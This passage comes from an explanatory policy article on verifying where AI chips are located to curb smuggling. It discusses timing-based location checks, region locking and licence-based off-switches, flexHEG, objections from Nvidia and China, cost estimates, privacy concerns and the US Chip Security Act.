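Their main finding is that timing-based location checks seem "both feasible and relatively cheap" to add in the near future, using software alone. They think manufacturers would probably prefer a software-only approach because a chip has little room for extra circuits. They suggest that chip designers start experimenting with the checks on the chips most at risk of diversion. The checks might also help trade, since governments that can verify where chips are have less need for bans or licence requirements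 covering whole countries.

Brass and Aarne also describe what regulators could do about a chip that is in the wrong place or whose location cannot be verified. They could send investigators to it, or track it down if it is stolen or missing. They could also slow it until the owner shows that it is being used legitimately, or disable it completely with region locking. Investigators need only the report, but slowing or disabling a chip requires a function that overrides its owner.

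The paper says remote shutdown and throttling could come later, once suitable on-chip mechanisms exist. It also says regulators could deny operating licences to smugglers "if such a requirement is implemented". But it counts all of these among the benefits of location verification, so an owner who fears remote shutdown has some reason to see reporting as the first step towards it.

### The risks of disabling chips

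Disabling chips makes false alarms much more expensive. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Wrongly disabling 10,000 of them for a day would cost their owner $480,000 in lost rent, besides any damage to customers' work. Investigating the same false alarm might take an official a few days. Brass and Aarne suspected that more than half of compliant chips might fail the strictest time limit, which would make region locking unusable under that limit.

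A remote off-switch would also be valuable to an attacker, who could shut down many data centres at once. An attacker who broke into a reporting system could learn where chips were or falsify the records, but the chips would keep working. This difference is smaller than it looks, because manufacturers can already send new firmware to chips after sale. Anyone who could sign Nvidia's firmware could in principle write a version that disables the chip, although owners would normally have to install it.

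Region locking would also give owners a stronger reason to cheat. Brass and Aarne list avoiding remote shutdown among the motives for falsifying a location. Even an honest company with a poor internet connection might tamper with a check that could stop its business, and regulators would then find it harder to tell that company from a smuggler.

Starting with reports would let regulators measure how often the check is wrong before anyone's business depended on it. If the check proved reliable, they could consider attaching penalties later.

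### The case for licences

A smuggler can ignore a report and keep training models. Operating licences like those Aarne, Fist and Withers discussed address this weakness because they need periodic renewal. Disconnecting the chip from the internet would not help a smuggler, because the chip would stop working when its licence ran out. A buyer in China would have little reason to pay for a chip with a month left on its licence.

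James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute published a hardware design for this in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). It spreads thousands of small security blocks across each chip. The blocks check the signature on a licence and use fresh random numbers so that an owner cannot reuse an old licence. A well-equipped smuggler might bypass a single lock on a chip, but bypassing thousands would be far harder.

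This kind of licence carries less risk than a switch that someone can trigger remotely. A hacker could not stop the chip just by sending it a message, because the chip stops only when a new licence fails to arrive. If each licence lasted a month, officials would also have time to correct a mistake before it caused an outage. However, whoever issued the licences would have power over every chip that needed one. A long technical failure or a political dispute could shut down whole data centres, and anyone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips.

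*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes another proposal, flexHEG, which would check what a chip does instead of where it is. A separate processor would monitor how the chip is used, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor could enforce an agreed rule, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, without revealing the model to a regulator. The rule would apply wherever the chip was, so no one would need to know its location.

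FlexHEG has an advantage over location checks if the aim is to control dangerous uses of AI, because it would also cover rented chips and chips in permitted countries. It is less suited to enforcing today's export controls, which forbid certain buyers from having the chips at all.

Petrie's off-switch and flexHEG need new hardware, so they could not help with chips already sold. Manufacturers might be able to add a simple region lock sooner through firmware, but it would depend on the same imperfect key protection as a reporting feature, and its errors would do more harm. This is a good practical reason to start with reporting, but not to stop research on stronger mechanisms.

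### Objections from Nvidia and China

In an August 2025 Nvidia post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, chief security officer David Reber argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device that gave the government a way to read private communications. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. The argument is strong against a hidden or hard-wired switch, especially since the same chips run hospital and financial systems.

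This objection is much weaker against reporting. Reber himself distinguished kill switches from phone features such as "find my phone", which are optional software that the user controls. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool fitted that description when customers could choose whether to install it, but it is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since accepted that the company needs such tools. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone.

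China's objection shows that buyers may not trust the distinction between reporting and disabling. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and US experts' claims that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

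China has an interest in steering its companies towards domestic chips, but its suspicion had some basis. A foreign customer cannot easily check everything that Nvidia's firmware does, and members of Congress were openly proposing to track exported chips. China has since objected to the legislation as well. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's July 2026 reaction to plans to put three chip measures in the US defence bill.

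Lost sales in China matter less to Nvidia than they once did, because the US government already bars the company from selling its best chips there. The greater commercial danger is that buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia will choose a Chinese supplier because they fear Washington could track their data centres and later disable them.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who sponsors the Chip Security Act in the House, addressed this risk in a draft from August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. The amendment would require the Commerce Department to regularly assess how competitive foreign AI chips are. If foreign chips were undermining the law, Commerce could try to restrict them under US export rules and, if that failed, waive the law's requirements.

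The same draft also makes the opposite prediction, that security features could help sales by allowing larger shipments and faster approvals. Brass and Aarne make a similar argument about country-wide bans. The benefit depends on governments relaxing their rules for chips whose location can be verified. Buyers who get only the monitoring have less reason to welcome the features.

### Cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and another $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance. They call these figures "extremely tentative". For 50 landmarks, the costs would be:

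| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Running costs per year | $100,000 | $325,000 |
| Total over three years | $375,000 | $1,125,000 |
| Total over five years | $575,000 | $1,775,000 |

The total stays under $1 million for about nine years at the low prices, but passes it during the third year at the high prices. The later IAPS estimate is much higher, at about $25,000 per server, so 50 landmarks would cost $1.25 million a year, which is still little for a government.

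But servers are probably not the main expense. Both estimates leave out the engineers who would write and secure the software, the upkeep of a chip registry, and the officials who would investigate failed checks. They also omit the time chip owners would spend installing the feature and answering questions.

According to *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Those duties don't include following up thousands of failed location checks, so a system with many false alarms could cost considerably more.

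CBO also expects the bill's mandates on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year. That figure covers only companies that don't need an export licence but would have to give the government information on request. It excludes what chipmakers would spend on security features, because conditions attached to an export licence don't count as mandates under the accounting rules.

### Privacy

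Brass and Aarne say that their mechanisms would let owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, without allowing "invasive, unilateral monitoring". This is a fair description of the anti-smuggling check. In the Tokyo example, the check reveals the chip's identity and that it is within 933 kilometres of Osaka, but nothing about the model it is training or the data it is using. The landmark's operator could also keep the distance private and tell BIS only whether the chip passed.

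Some of their other uses would reveal much more. To find large clusters, regulators would have to locate chips to within several kilometres, and Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators could then roughly estimate the size of the model being trained. Their example is the reporting threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the precision common in training. A competitor would pay well to know where a company was building such a cluster and when it switched it on. Brass and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that precise locations may raise privacy and data-sensitivity problems.

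It is also doubtful that the monitoring would stay voluntary. An owner can always block a chip's replies, but Brass and Aarne count a chip that never reports, or stops reporting, as suspicious. Once regulators investigate chips that don't report, owners can't opt out without consequences. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would write this into law. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it requires a report to BIS if, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, a security mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted.

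Some compulsion seems justified, because a voluntary check would catch few smugglers. Export licences already come with conditions, and an inspector walking through a data centre may see more than a timing check reveals. The privacy risk depends largely on how precise the check is, who receives the results and how long they keep them. Brass and Aarne leave open whether manufacturers or an agency such as BIS should run the checks, and what oversight would prevent misuse. Both questions matter because Fleet Intelligence also collects power use and temperature, which can indicate how hard a chip is working.

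### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of verification, although it may not have to be done on the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. House and Senate leaders later agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

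On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed, and cites Bloomberg's report that leaders could release the defence package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good, but as of 4 December it was not yet law.

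Huizenga's 2025 draft would accept several kinds of chip security mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it still securely controls all of the chips
- timing checks by a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that Commerce decides can verify location with significant confidence.

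The third method is essentially Brass and Aarne's proposal. Newsroom America lists similar options in the 2026 bill.

The 2025 draft also says that nothing in it requires Commerce to order features that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to mandate location hardware. This leaves the decision to Commerce rather than banning such requirements. The draft does order a study of stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use. The study would cover their cost, their effect on performance, any new vulnerabilities, and how much an adversary would have to spend to defeat them on a large scale. Commerce would then have to require any improvements it identified.

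The committee's 2026 version is more cautious. Rehman points out that it says Commerce "may" require the stronger mechanisms, where the 2025 bill said "shall". It also gives Commerce a year to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes. Huizenga's later 2026 proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, also begins with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. It is not yet settled whether the final defence bill will keep the clause on kill switches.

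The basic requirement has also become easier for a light feature to meet. The 2025 draft required a mechanism that permits "location verification", whereas the committee's version requires reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. A chip could meet the new requirement by showing that it is not in China, without giving its exact position.

Commerce could also choose audits and leave the chips unchanged. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The objection is good, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly had time to set out dummy servers before inspectors arrived. A timing check would be harder to prepare for, because a landmark can send a chip a challenge at any hour.
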